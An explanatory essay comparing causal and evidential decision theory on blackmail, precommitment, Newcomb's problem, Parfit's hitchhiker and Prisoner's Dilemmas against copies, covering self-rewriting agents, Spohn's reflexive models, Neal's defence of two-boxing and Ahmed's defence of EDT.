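# Replacing causal decision theory: the candidates for handling precommitment and source-code cooperation

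## The problem: causal decision theory against opponents who commit first

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. Its two leading accounts are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Under CDT, the agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, while under EDT it should choose the act it would be most glad to learn it had performed. The two rules mostly lead to the same choice in ordinary situations, but they can differ when someone else has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. In some of these cases, an agent does badly under either rule.

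Blackmail and bargaining are the clearest examples. A blackmailer who knows that a victim will give in has a reason to send the threat. Similarly, if a bargainer knows that the other side will accept any offer, however small, he has a reason to make a small one and make it final. The victim and the other side may choose sensibly among their remaining options, but they would have done better with a reputation for stubbornness. Economists have studied this tactic since the 1950s, and since 1969 philosophers have argued over a closely related problem in which the other party only predicts the choice.

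### Two ways to compute expected utility

Both theories rank acts by expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. The weights have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who doesn't study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing.

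CDT and EDT differ over what "if the agent performs the act" means. Here *a* is an act, *o* is an outcome, U(*o*) is its utility and *x* is everything the agent has observed so far. The sums run over all possible outcomes.

CDT: choose the *a* with the highest Σ P(*o* | do(*a*), *x*) · U(*o*)

EDT: choose the *a* with the highest Σ P(*o* | *a*, *x*) · U(*o*)

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, state both rules in essentially this form, although they want to replace both. The "do" in the first formula is an operation that Judea Pearl introduced for reasoning about causes. In her model of what causes what, the agent sets the act to *a*, recomputes the act's effects, and leaves everything else unchanged. In the second formula, she conditions on *a*, which means that she treats the act as evidence, as if she had read in a report that she did it, and revises her beliefs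 about anything it bears on, including events that were over before she chose.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an agent who may pick up only one of two banknotes, a 1-dollar bill or a 100-dollar bill. An observer who learned that she took the 1-dollar bill would guess that she had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is buying 1-dollar bills for 1,000 dollars. But if she simply took the 1 instead of the 100, she would be 99 dollars poorer.

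Pearl's operation is one of several ways to formulate CDT. Robert Stalnaker proposed an earlier version in a 1972 letter, using the probability of "if I did *a*, then *o* would follow", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions agree on any case that meets their shared background assumptions. They also agree on the cases below.

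### A blackmail case with numbers

Suppose a blackmailer holds a secret whose release would cost the victim 100. The blackmailer can demand 10 for silence. Making the threat costs the blackmailer 1, and once it is made, the secret is released automatically unless the victim pays. Each cell lists the blackmailer's payoff first.

| | Victim would pay | Victim would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 9, −10 | −1, −100 |
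| No threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The automatic release matters because a blackmailer who has to publish the secret in person may not want to after a refusal, in which case the victim can call the bluff. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out in a case they call Mechanical Blackmail, where the blackmailer starts a computer program that will publish the material and that only the victim's payment can stop.

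Once the threat has arrived, the CDT formula assigns −10 to paying and −100 to refusing, so a CDT victim pays. An EDT victim also pays, because the threat is already among the observations *x* and the victim's own act provides no further evidence about whether it was made. The blackmailer can calculate this before making the threat, and expects 9 from threatening and 0 from holding back. Against a victim who pays with probability *q*, the blackmailer expects 10*q* − 1 from threatening, which is positive only if *q* is above 0.1. A victim with a firm reputation for never paying therefore gets no threat and loses nothing.

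Blackmailers sometimes wrongly expect payment, and the refuser then loses 100. If this happens with probability *e*, someone with a standing disposition to refuse loses 100*e* on average, while a predictable payer loses 10. Refusing is therefore better as long as *e* is below 10%.

*Blackmail, promises and self-punishment* (Pruss 2015) makes the point in terms of character. The victim, Patrick, follows CDT and pays the blackmailer because paying is the better option for him. He would have been better off as the sort of person who refuses blackmailers, because the blackmailer, who is a very good judge of him, would not have risked blackmailing him.

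A defender of CDT can accept all of this arithmetic but deny that it counts against paying. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says decision theorists commonly accept that an irrational agent would fare better in some situations, and his first example is blackmail. He stipulates that the victim will never be in a similar position again, so refusing cannot send a signal to later blackmailers. He therefore sees no reason for the victim to care what would have made the threat less likely: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He also grants that neither he nor his opponents can prove their verdict from neutral premises.

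### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how people get into the blackmailer's position and how they stay out of the victim's. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one example, a buyer to whom a house is worth 20,000 dollars wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than 16,000. The seller has little reason to believe him if he just says so. But if he makes an enforceable, recorded bet with a third party under which he forfeits 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000, any higher price would cost him more in total than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this, and has to take 16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gets the price he wants by making every higher price worse for himself.

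This is precommitment: fixing a later choice in advance so that one can no longer change it, usually to influence someone who can see as much. The device needs to be both visible and irreversible. If the seller never hears of the bet, the buyer has given up his freedom for nothing. If the seller can find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the bet cancelled, the haggling starts again with one more person in it. (The idea itself came early and from an odd direction: Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalls hitting on it in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and not the book.)

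Schelling then sets aside the practical obstacles and imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind the speaker absolutely. If each side knows the other's limit, the first to name a price with those words gets it, because the other side can then only accept or refuse, and it accepts.

The ultimatum game isolates that final step. A proposer offers a split of 10 units. If the responder accepts, they divide the units as proposed, and if she rejects, both get nothing. Suppose the responder sees the proposer commit to keeping 9. A CDT responder accepts because she gets 1 by accepting and 0 by rejecting, and an EDT responder does the same. If the proposer had been sure that she would reject anything below 5, his best commitment would have been an even split, which would have given her 4 more units.

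Blackmail is closely related to the low offer. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Duller blackmail definitions*, wedrifid suggested that calling something blackmail is just how deciding to refuse in an ultimatum game feels from the inside. One difference is that the responder who gets 1 unit still gains from meeting the proposer, while the blackmail victim would prefer never to have met the blackmailer.

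Schelling also considered how a person can protect herself from a threat by committing first. If she has already bound herself to refuse, the threat can only lead to harm for both sides, so a sensible opponent does not make it. For example, traffic police carried numbered tickets that they could not erase, so a driver could not usefully threaten an officer who had written down the licence number before speaking to him. Some trucks carried a sign saying that the driver had no control over the alarm and lock. Schelling warns that a show of obstinacy does no good once the other side has committed itself and the messenger is at the door.

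CDT can recommend precommitment. An agent who publicly binds herself to refuse blackmail early enough causes blackmailers to stay away, and that effect matters under CDT like any other. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both CDT and EDT agents would pay for the chance to bind themselves against Mechanical Blackmail. The problem arises when an agent did not see the threat coming or had no way to bind herself. When the letter arrives, she can see which commitment would have saved her, but if she follows CDT, she still pays.

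### Predictors without a grudge

The blackmailer and the proposer would both be unwise to move first unless they could predict the reply fairly well. The philosophical literature studies this kind of prediction without the hostility. In this literature, a predictor is a party that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, which Nozick published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already filled the opaque box if she expected the agent to take it alone, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The contents will not change now.

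Let *r* be the probability that the opaque box is full. CDT holds *r* fixed whichever act the agent chooses, because the choice has no causal effect on the box's contents. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of 1,000,000*r* dollars, and taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000*r* + 1,000 dollars, so CDT recommends taking both whatever the value of *r*. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the CDT agent usually finds the opaque box empty and leaves with 1,000 dollars.

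Under EDT, the agent's choice is evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right with probability *p* whichever way the agent chooses, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000. EDT therefore favours one box whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005, which is hardly better than a coin toss. At 99% accuracy, taking one box is worth 990,000 dollars and taking both is worth 11,000.

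When one-boxers point out that they end up richer, causal decision theorists reply that the problem is set up to reward irrationality, and that a rational person can lose under those conditions. They maintain this even when the predictor is perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Howard Sobel for the argument that a one-boxer who is certain to get the million would still have done better by taking both boxes, because the thousand was there to take. The entry adds a more conciliatory reply, that a rational person might well cultivate a disposition to take one box ahead of time. Causal decision theorists can approve of cultivating the disposition while still calling the act itself irrational.

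An agent who follows EDT ends up with more money in Newcomb's problem, but EDT does not help in Parfit's hitchhiker, a case that originated with Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay 1,000 dollars on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy and leaves liars behind. Dying is as bad for the agent as losing 1,000,000 dollars.

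Once in the city, a CDT agent gains nothing by paying. An EDT agent has already observed that she is safe, so paying would only be evidence that she is 1,000 dollars poorer. Both would therefore keep the money, and because they know this in the desert, neither can honestly say that she will pay. Suppose the driver is right 99% of the time about honest and dishonest passengers alike. An agent who would pay loses on average 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,990 dollars, while an agent who would keep the money loses 990,000. The agent does badly because she cannot make a promise she would like to make, even though the driver is not her adversary. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a binding contract would solve the problem, but she has no way to make one in the desert.

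The problem can also arise without a predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

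Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent and faces the same choice. Under CDT, she assumes that her choice cannot affect the copy's. If the copy cooperates with probability *s*, cooperating is worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1 + 2*s*, so defecting is better by 1 whatever *s* is. She therefore defects, the copy defects by the same reasoning, and each gets 1 when both could have had 2. Under EDT, she expects the copy to match her choice, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, and she cooperates. If the other player merely resembles her and matches her choice with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3 − 2*p*, so she cooperates only if *p* is above 75%.

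David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is a version of Newcomb's problem. Like the prediction, the copy's choice is correlated with the agent's act but not caused by it. Gibbard and Harper had made the same observation a year earlier.

### Source code that an opponent can read

Schelling's list of ways to commit includes using a bargaining agent, a representative whose instructions the other side can see and knows are difficult or impossible to change. He was thinking of messengers and of negotiators bound by legislation. A computer program that plays on someone's behalf fits the description even better, provided that the opponent can read its source code and nobody can alter it during play. A line in the program that rejects every offer below 5 commits the player as the bet commits the house buyer, but there is no third party who could be paid to release the player.

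An opponent who has the agent's source code can also predict its choices, by running the program on each offer she is considering and seeing which ones it accepts. In this setting, a commitment to refuse is equivalent to a predictable refusal, because the opponent can read the line of code that produces the refusal.

That is a disadvantage for a program that implements CDT. Its code is as readable and as fixed as the stubborn program's, and an opponent who reads it learns that it will take the best option she leaves it. It will pay 10 to avoid losing 100, and it will accept 1 out of 10, so its owner has in effect published a commitment to give in. Such a program is exploitable, meaning that an opponent can reliably leave it worse off than it could have been by choosing otherwise.

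Predictors and committed opponents pose the same problem for CDT because both move first. In every case above, another party makes a threat, makes an offer or seals a box before the agent acts, and that move depends on what she is going to do. CDT holds the past fixed while comparing her acts, which is the purpose of the "do" in the formula, so its calculation leaves out the link between her choice and the earlier move. An opponent who commits first relies on that link. He gains nothing by committing against someone who refuses, since the proposer who insisted on 9 gets 0 and the blackmailer loses 1. He benefits when he can foresee that the other side will yield. Schelling noticed that committing is also dangerous for the person who does it in a variant where the parties bargain by letter, because each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale.

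Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes into account what an act reveals about a prediction the agent has not yet seen, which is enough for an EDT agent to succeed in Newcomb's problem and against a copy of herself. Once she has seen the result of the prediction, her act gives her no further evidence about it, so she fails in Parfit's hitchhiker problem and pays the blackmailer.

Theorists disagree about what a rational agent should follow instead of CDT, if anything. Some would keep CDT and have the agent bind or rewrite herself before anyone predicts what she will do. Others would replace CDT with a different rule, and game theorists have studied changing the game so that players submit programs that read one another. People have asked for a peer-reviewed alternative to CDT since at least 2010. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented one candidate, functional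 decision theory, in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Yudkowsky and Soares had earlier submitted a longer paper to a philosophy journal, where Schwarz refereed it and recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it.

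## Keeping causal decision theory and letting agents bind themselves

The most conservative option is to keep CDT as it is. Its defenders can say that the blackmail victim pays because she starts thinking too late. If she had thought about blackmail a week earlier, CDT would have led her to become someone who refuses to pay. On this view, an agent needs foresight and a way to bind herself to a resolution, but not a new theory.

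### Rewriting before the letter arrives

In the blackmail case, making a threat costs the blackmailer 1, he demands 10, and release of the secret would cost the victim 100. Suppose the victim is a program that can edit its own source code, and the blackmailer will read that code tomorrow before he decides whether to threaten. If the program leaves its code alone, he will see that it would pay, send the threat and collect 10. If it rewrites itself to refuse all such threats, he will see that a threat would only cost him 1, and he will stay away. Both outcomes are causal consequences of what the program does today. CDT therefore values rewriting at 10 more than leaving the code alone, and the program should rewrite itself at any cost below 10.

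Rewriting its code gains the agent less if blackmailers are rare or often misjudge whether it will pay. Let *b* be the probability that a blackmailer turns up, and *e*, as before, the probability that he wrongly expects payment. The average gain is *b*(10 − 100*e*), which is 4 when *b* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.02. If *e* is above 0.1, rewriting loses on average, so a CDT agent leaves its code unchanged.

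Yudkowsky (2010) makes the same comparison for Newcomb's problem in *Timeless Decision Theory*. A CDT agent who expects to meet the predictor can keep her algorithm, which causes the opaque box to be empty and earns her $1,000, or add an exception for this problem that has her take only the opaque box, which causes it to be full and earns her $1,000,000.

A causal agent can bind herself without listing every such problem in advance. Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent called Reena, who fears she may face one without warning, and a second agent called Gloria, who always makes the choice with the highest payoff, given that others may have predicted it. Reena can resolve to do whatever Gloria would do in any problem where the payoffs depend only on what the agent chooses or would choose. Yudkowsky writes that this resolution turns Reena wholly into Gloria.

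He means this as a criticism. An agent who would rather run a different algorithm is, in his term, reflectively inconsistent. But a defender of CDT can take the same story as a success, since Reena used CDT to find the better algorithm and install it. Yudkowsky also concedes that wanting to rewrite oneself isn't always a bad sign. If a superintelligence threatens to kill an agent's daughter unless she picks a box by alphabetical order, she should rewrite herself to pick alphabetically, and this does nothing to discredit maximising expected utility. He thinks Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor responds only to the choice and doesn't care how the agent reached it. (The argument from riches, that CDT must be wrong because its followers end up poorer, depends on this difference.)

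Defenders also deny that an agent who binds herself must be at odds with herself. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because he expects his preferences to change when he hears the Sirens. The CDT agent's preferences don't change, since she prefers 1,001,000 dollars to 1,000,000 both before and after the prediction. She binds herself to influence someone else, as Schelling's house buyer does. Yudkowsky replies that Newcomb's predictor is just as accurate about people who decide on the spot as about people who bound themselves beforehand, so both kinds of one-boxer get the million. Gloria, who decides on the spot, then saves whatever the CDT agent spends on binding herself.

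### What the rewriting cannot reach

The more serious difficulty is that a CDT agent values rewriting itself for the causal consequences, and those consequences cannot include changing a prediction that somebody has already made.

Suppose an agent can rewrite herself on 10 March. An early predictor examined her on 1 March and has already filled a pair of boxes. A late predictor, who is always right, will examine her on 20 March and fill another pair. On 30 March she will choose from both pairs. Let *r* be the probability she gives to the early predictor's opaque box being full. On 10 March she can leave herself unchanged, become someone who takes only the opaque box from each pair, or become someone who checks the date of each prediction before choosing.

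| Successor | Early predictor's boxes | Late predictor's boxes | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes each time | 1,000,000*r* + 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000*r* + 2,000 |
| Takes one box each time | 1,000,000*r* | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000*r* + 1,000,000 |
| Takes both from the early predictor, one from the late | 1,000,000*r* + 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000*r* + 1,001,000 |

Because *r* is the same in every row, the successor that goes by the date is 1,000 dollars ahead of the consistent one-boxer whatever *r* is, so a CDT agent builds that successor. If the early predictor foresaw on 1 March what she would do on 10 March, he left his opaque box empty, and she ends up with 1,001,000 dollars, whereas a person who had always been disposed to take one box would have 2,000,000.

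The entry *Son of CDT* in Arbital, an online reference work, gives this successor its usual name. The successor takes one box if the predictor examined it after the CDT agent wrote its code, a moment the entry describes as having "magical significance" to the successor.

An agent writes in the exception for old predictions because it would earn her an extra 1,000 dollars if she ever met a predictor who had already moved. The exception is worth that amount multiplied by the probability of such a meeting. If she is certain that no such predictor exists, it is worth nothing to her and she may leave it out.

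The same limit applies to blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer read the program's old code on 8 March and posted his threat on 9 March, with the secret set to go out automatically. The successor refuses threats from anyone who reads the new code, but it pays this blackmailer because on 10 March the choice is between losing 10 and losing 100. The limit also applies to copies. If somebody copies the agent after she rewrites her code, and neither copy can tell which is the original, the new code determines what both do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and she will have written it to cooperate. But her rewriting has no causal effect on what a copy that split off on 1 March does, so her successor defects against that copy.

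Yudkowsky uses the limit to argue for Gloria. When a causal agent finds herself in the middle of Newcomb's problem, it is "already too late", in his words, for her to affect the box, while Gloria needs no warning. Gloria therefore does better than a resolute causal agent whenever the details of the problem come out only after the predictor has moved. "Wholly" is also too strong a word for Reena's conversion, because Yudkowsky has her reason before the predictor moves, and she has no cause to imitate Gloria when facing a predictor who moved before her resolution.

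How much an agent loses through this depends on how early others started to predict her. A program that rewrites itself on its first day of use will face few predictions made before the rewrite, although someone may have studied its design earlier. A person has been giving evidence about her character since childhood. A committed causal theorist will accept the loss in either case, reasoning that the early predictor's box was full or empty before 10 March and no rewriting could change it. This is the original argument for taking both boxes, applied to an earlier decision. Letting agents bind themselves leaves fewer cases in dispute between the two sides but does not settle those that remain.

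### Whether people can do it

A program can easily bind itself by storing a decision and looking it up when the situation arises, instead of recomputing it. People are less able to do this. In his own example, Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine humans who have evolved, or engineered, a capacity to make resolutions and carry them out with no chance of second thoughts.

Critics of the binding strategy object that someone who resolves on Monday to take one box on Friday still has to decide on Friday. By then the resolution doesn't bind her, and keeping it has no causal effect on what is in the box, so if she follows CDT, she takes both. An accurate predictor knew this on Monday, so the resolution didn't get her the million.

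There are two possible replies to the objection that some people can't bind themselves. The first is that this inability is a matter of degree, since people do carry out plans without reopening them at every step, and they get better at it with practice. The second is that the weakness is a fact about people and has no bearing on which theory is correct. The second reply is a larger concession than it seems, because a decision theory is supposed to tell an agent what to do with the options she has, and someone who can't bind herself doesn't have that option.

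### Spohn: the decision as a cause

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, a two-boxer since 1976, later came to think that a causal theorist can take one box without any special device. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he approaches Newcomb's problem through the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers an agent 10,000 dollars if a brain scan at midnight shows that she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The money depends only on the scan, so by noon she will have no reason left to drink. Because she can see this the evening before, it is hard to see how she could honestly form the intention.

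Spohn's diagnosis is that the usual models leave out the decision. They contain the act and the events around it, with arrows from causes to effects. He adds a separate variable for the agent's state of mind, meaning the beliefs and desires that end in an intention and then cause the act. He calls a model with this variable reflexive, because in it the agent reflects on how her own decision comes about and what else it causes. For Newcomb's problem, the relevant causal arrows are:

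Ordinary model: choice → money; prediction → money

Reflexive model: decision → choice → money; decision → prediction → money

In the ordinary model, nothing connects the choice to the prediction, and the CDT agent takes both boxes. In the reflexive model, the decision causes both the choice and the prediction. CDT then gives the two decisions the same expected values that EDT gives the two acts, so taking one box has the higher expected value if the predictor is noticeably better than chance. Every arrow in this model is still an ordinary causal one. Similarly, in the toxin puzzle, an intention formed before midnight causes both the scan result and the drinking, and 10,000 dollars outweighs a few hours of sickness.

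Spohn doesn't treat every correlation this way. If a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless, he agrees with other causal theorists that a person with the desire should smoke. But if the desire itself caused the cancer, by some route other than smoking, she would do better not to have the desire. In Ellery Eells's earlier reflexive model of Newcomb's problem, some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the decision. An agent who knows her decision learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so she takes both boxes. Spohn instead makes the decision itself the common cause of the prediction and the act.

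For this to work, the agent has to decide before the prediction is made. That is possible in the toxin puzzle, where she hears of the offer in the evening and has until midnight. In Newcomb's problem, she may hear of the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one box all along, simply by being rational, and that she discovers this commitment when she deliberates. He compares the commitment to her belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which she held for years without considering the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

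The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that people can reconsider a view and come to a different conclusion. Spohn's model excludes this because "being decided", as he uses the phrase, includes refusing to reconsider. His agent therefore needs the same power to bind herself that Reena needs, and he assumes that his agent has it. The model also can't help an agent who seeks advice after looking inward and finding that she was never committed to one box. She can't use it to become committed now, because her decision would come after the prediction. The ordinary model is the right one for her, and she takes both boxes.

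### Neal: two boxes from any predictor who could exist

Neal defends CDT without asking agents to bind themselves. He thinks the debate has gone on for 57 years because philosophers rarely say how the predictor works. Once they do, he argues, CDT gives the right answer in every version.

Neal begins with a predictor who could exist today. She sorts people into categories by ordinary facts such as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course. To find out how often each category takes one box, she runs a sample of people through a fake version of the problem and deceives them about her track record. He grants that she would need money and few scruples about deception. She then predicts each person's choice from their category, sometimes randomizing so that she is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers.

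In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor does best by filling the opaque box for everyone in the smaller group and for 13.9% of the larger group, which makes her right 77% of the time. His figures imply the following average winnings in dollars.

| | Opaque box full | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
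|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 13.9% | 139,000 | 140,000 |
| Smaller group | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 31% | about 770,000 | about 231,000 |

One-boxers are far richer overall because most of them belong to the smaller group. Within each group, two-boxers are $1,000 ahead. For a participant who doesn't know her group, taking one box is evidence that she is in the smaller one, but it doesn't put her there. If she knew her group and how the predictor treats it, she would learn nothing more about the box from her choice, and an EDT agent would take both boxes too.

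Neal adds an "impersonal" version to strengthen the intuition. The predictor makes a single prediction for a whole population, such as the adults of Toronto, and fills everyone's opaque box if most of them would take one box. Participants know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. Someone who thinks these equally likely and considers herself typical should, if she takes one box, be 80% confident that it is full. Under EDT, taking one box is then worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000. Yet everyone's opaque box contains the same amount, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

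From there Neal argues back to the standard problem. If a participant knows what links her choice to the prediction, she should take both boxes, whether the link is genes, schooling or books she has read. He concludes that she should also take both if she doesn't know the link. Neal quotes Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT and had already disputed this kind of step. Ahmed says that her act is evidence about the box before she learns about the link but not afterwards, so she faces two different problems and may rationally answer them differently. Neal's examples make the causal answer more appealing, but they don't refute someone who holds that evidence of this kind matters to choice.

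### When the predictor is almost never wrong

Neal argues that a predictor could be right 99.99% of the time only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail, because categories wouldn't be accurate enough. He allows that such a simulation may never be possible. He then adds functionalism, the view that a mind consists in how its states work together, so that anything organised in the right way has the same experiences. If functionalism is true, the simulated participant is conscious and believes she is standing in front of two boxes. The real participant has the same experience, so she can't tell whether she is real or simulated.

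If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put 1,000,000 dollars in the real box. If she is the real participant, taking one box costs her 1,000 dollars. Let *h* be the probability that she is the simulation, and suppose she wants the real participant to have as much money as possible. CDT then favors taking one box when 1,000,000*h* is greater than 1,000(1 − *h*), which means *h* is above 1/1001, or about 0.1%. If she thinks the two possibilities equally likely, taking one box is better by an expected 499,500 dollars. Neal notes that if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, a participant may do best to choose at random.

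The dependence on functionalism is less of a weakness than it first appears. A participant who is certain that no simulation could be conscious can infer from her own experience that she is real, and she should take both boxes. But suppose she gives functionalism a probability *f* and, if it is true, thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated. Then *h* is *f*/2, and she should take one box as long as *f* is above about 0.2%. The assumption matters more when the prize is smaller. If the opaque box holds 10,000 dollars instead of 1,000,000, *f* has to be above about 18%.

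The assumption about what she wants is harder to defend. A simulated participant never receives the money. If she cares only about what she will get herself, one-boxing gains her nothing if she is simulated and loses her 1,000 dollars if she is real, so under CDT she takes both boxes. To one-box, she must care about the winnings of the person she may be a simulation of, which might seem natural because the two share their memories and plans. However, Neal's own statement of Newcomb's problem excludes any concern for what other participants receive, so the argument works only if the real participant doesn't count as someone else. He acknowledges that readers may think the simulation scenario breaks the rules of the problem.

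The argument also helps a blackmail victim less than it helps a participant in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the blackmailer simulates the victim reading his letter before he decides whether to send it, and the victim cares about what happens to her real self. If she expects to pay, both the simulated and the real victim will read a letter, and she may be either. Refusing saves the real victim 10 if she is the simulation and costs an extra 90 if she is real, so at even odds she pays. If she expects to refuse, the blackmailer will never send a real letter, so she infers that any letter she reads is simulated, and she refuses. In both cases she does what she expected to do, so a CDT victim who starts out expecting to pay has no reason to change.

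An opponent who has the source code can also predict a program without running it, by finding the line that accepts any offer above zero. Even if he does run it, a program of a few lines is unlikely to be conscious. It has no grounds for wondering whether it is the simulated copy, so Neal's argument gives it no reason to turn down a low offer.

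## Evidential decision theory as the replacement

A CDT agent who precommits today still defects against a copy that split off last week, but evidential decision theory (EDT) has her cooperate with it. EDT was also the first of the proposed replacements for CDT to have a complete mathematical statement. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey published it in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965, four years before Newcomb's problem appeared in print. Gibbard and Harper distinguished it from a causal theory in 1978.

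### Jeffrey's theory and Ahmed's defence

In Jeffrey's theory, acts are propositions, just as states of the world are. An agent assigns a probability to "I take both boxes" just as she does to "the opaque box is full", and the probability of a state *s* given an act *a* follows from the ordinary definition, P(*s* | *a*) = P(*s* and *a*) / P(*a*). An agent with coherent beliefs already has these probabilities and needs no model of what causes what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Jeffrey with a representation theorem, according to which an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions, such as transitivity, ranks her options by his formula under some assignment of probabilities and utilities. However, because the definition divides by P(*a*), it gives no value to an act that the agent is certain she won't perform.

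Arif Ahmed defends Jeffrey's version in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He looks for cases in economics, quantum mechanics and philosophy where causal knowledge seems to matter to a decision, and argues that an agent can do without it. In *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), he sums up the view as advice to think about what one's decisions reveal instead of what they cause.

Ahmed also argues that EDT is simpler to apply, since a CDT agent needs very detailed hypotheses about the chance of each outcome under each option. Schwarz, in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, answers that this depends on which kind of preference one takes as basic. Ahmed starts from a preference for one piece of news over another, and EDT follows from that in one line. If he had started from a preference about how good it would be if something were true, CDT would have had the short derivation.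 Schwarz grants that EDT is conceptually simpler but denies that CDT needs a special metaphysics of causation.

Most of Ahmed's case rests on examples. Weirich's (2015) review of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* describes one called Betting on the Past. Alice believes that her choices are free and that the past determines them. Let *P* be the proposition that the past caused her to take the second of two bets. The first bet pays 10 dollars if *P* is true and loses 1 dollar if it is false. The second pays 1 dollar if *P* is true and loses 10 dollars if it is false. The first bet is better by 9 dollars whether or not *P* is true, so CDT recommends it. But if Alice takes the first bet, *P* is false and she loses 1 dollar, while if she takes the second, *P* is true and she wins 1 dollar. Ahmed thinks the second bet is clearly right. A causal theorist replies that when Alice takes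 the first bet and loses 1 dollar, she would have lost 10 dollars by taking the second.

His Newcomb-Insurance problem turns the two-boxers' favourite argument against them. They say that a one-boxer knowingly does worse than she could have done. Here the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds 100 dollars if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone. Before opening it, the agent must bet on the prediction. A bet that it was right wins 25 or loses 75, and a bet that it was wrong wins 75 or loses 25. If a CDT agent takes both boxes and then bets on the reliable predictor, she gets 25 in total whatever the prediction was. If she had taken one box and bet against the predictor, she would have had 75, again whatever the prediction was. (An EDT agent takes one box and bets on the predictor, which is worth 105 on average at 90% accuracy.)

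Weirich replies that an agent directly controls only her current choice, and that a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but Weirich also concedes that a CDT agent would sometimes want to bind herself to both steps at the outset if she could, which is the difficulty the binding strategy was meant to address.

### How much likeness cooperation requires

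In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, an EDT agent cooperates only if the other player is more than 75% likely to match her choice. The table shows how the value of each option changes with that probability.

| Probability of a match | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The 75% threshold is a special case of a formula in Lewis (1979), *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. Lewis averages the probability that the players match if the agent cooperates and the probability that they match if she defects. Let *r* be what she gains by defecting divided by what she gains from the other's cooperation. EDT recommends cooperating when the average is above (1 + *r*)/2. With the payoffs used for the table, defecting adds 1 and the other's cooperation adds 2, so *r* is 0.5 and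 the threshold is 0.75. In Lewis's own version, each prisoner can take 1,000 dollars, and each receives 1,000,000 dollars if the other doesn't take the 1,000. There *r* is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005, the same as in Newcomb's problem.

An equivalent test is often easier to use. EDT recommends cooperating when the probability that the other player cooperates is more than *r* higher if she cooperates than if she defects. If he cooperates 90% of the time regardless of what kind of player he faces, the difference is zero, and an EDT agent defects.

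CDT recommends defecting because it yields 1 more whatever the other player does. The student who decided not to study reasoned the same way, and both CDT and EDT reject his argument because passing depends on studying. They differ on which kind of dependence matters. According to Weirich, Ahmed accepts such reasoning only when the states are evidentially independent of the acts, while causal theorists accept it whenever the states are causally independent of the acts, as a copy's choice is of the player's.

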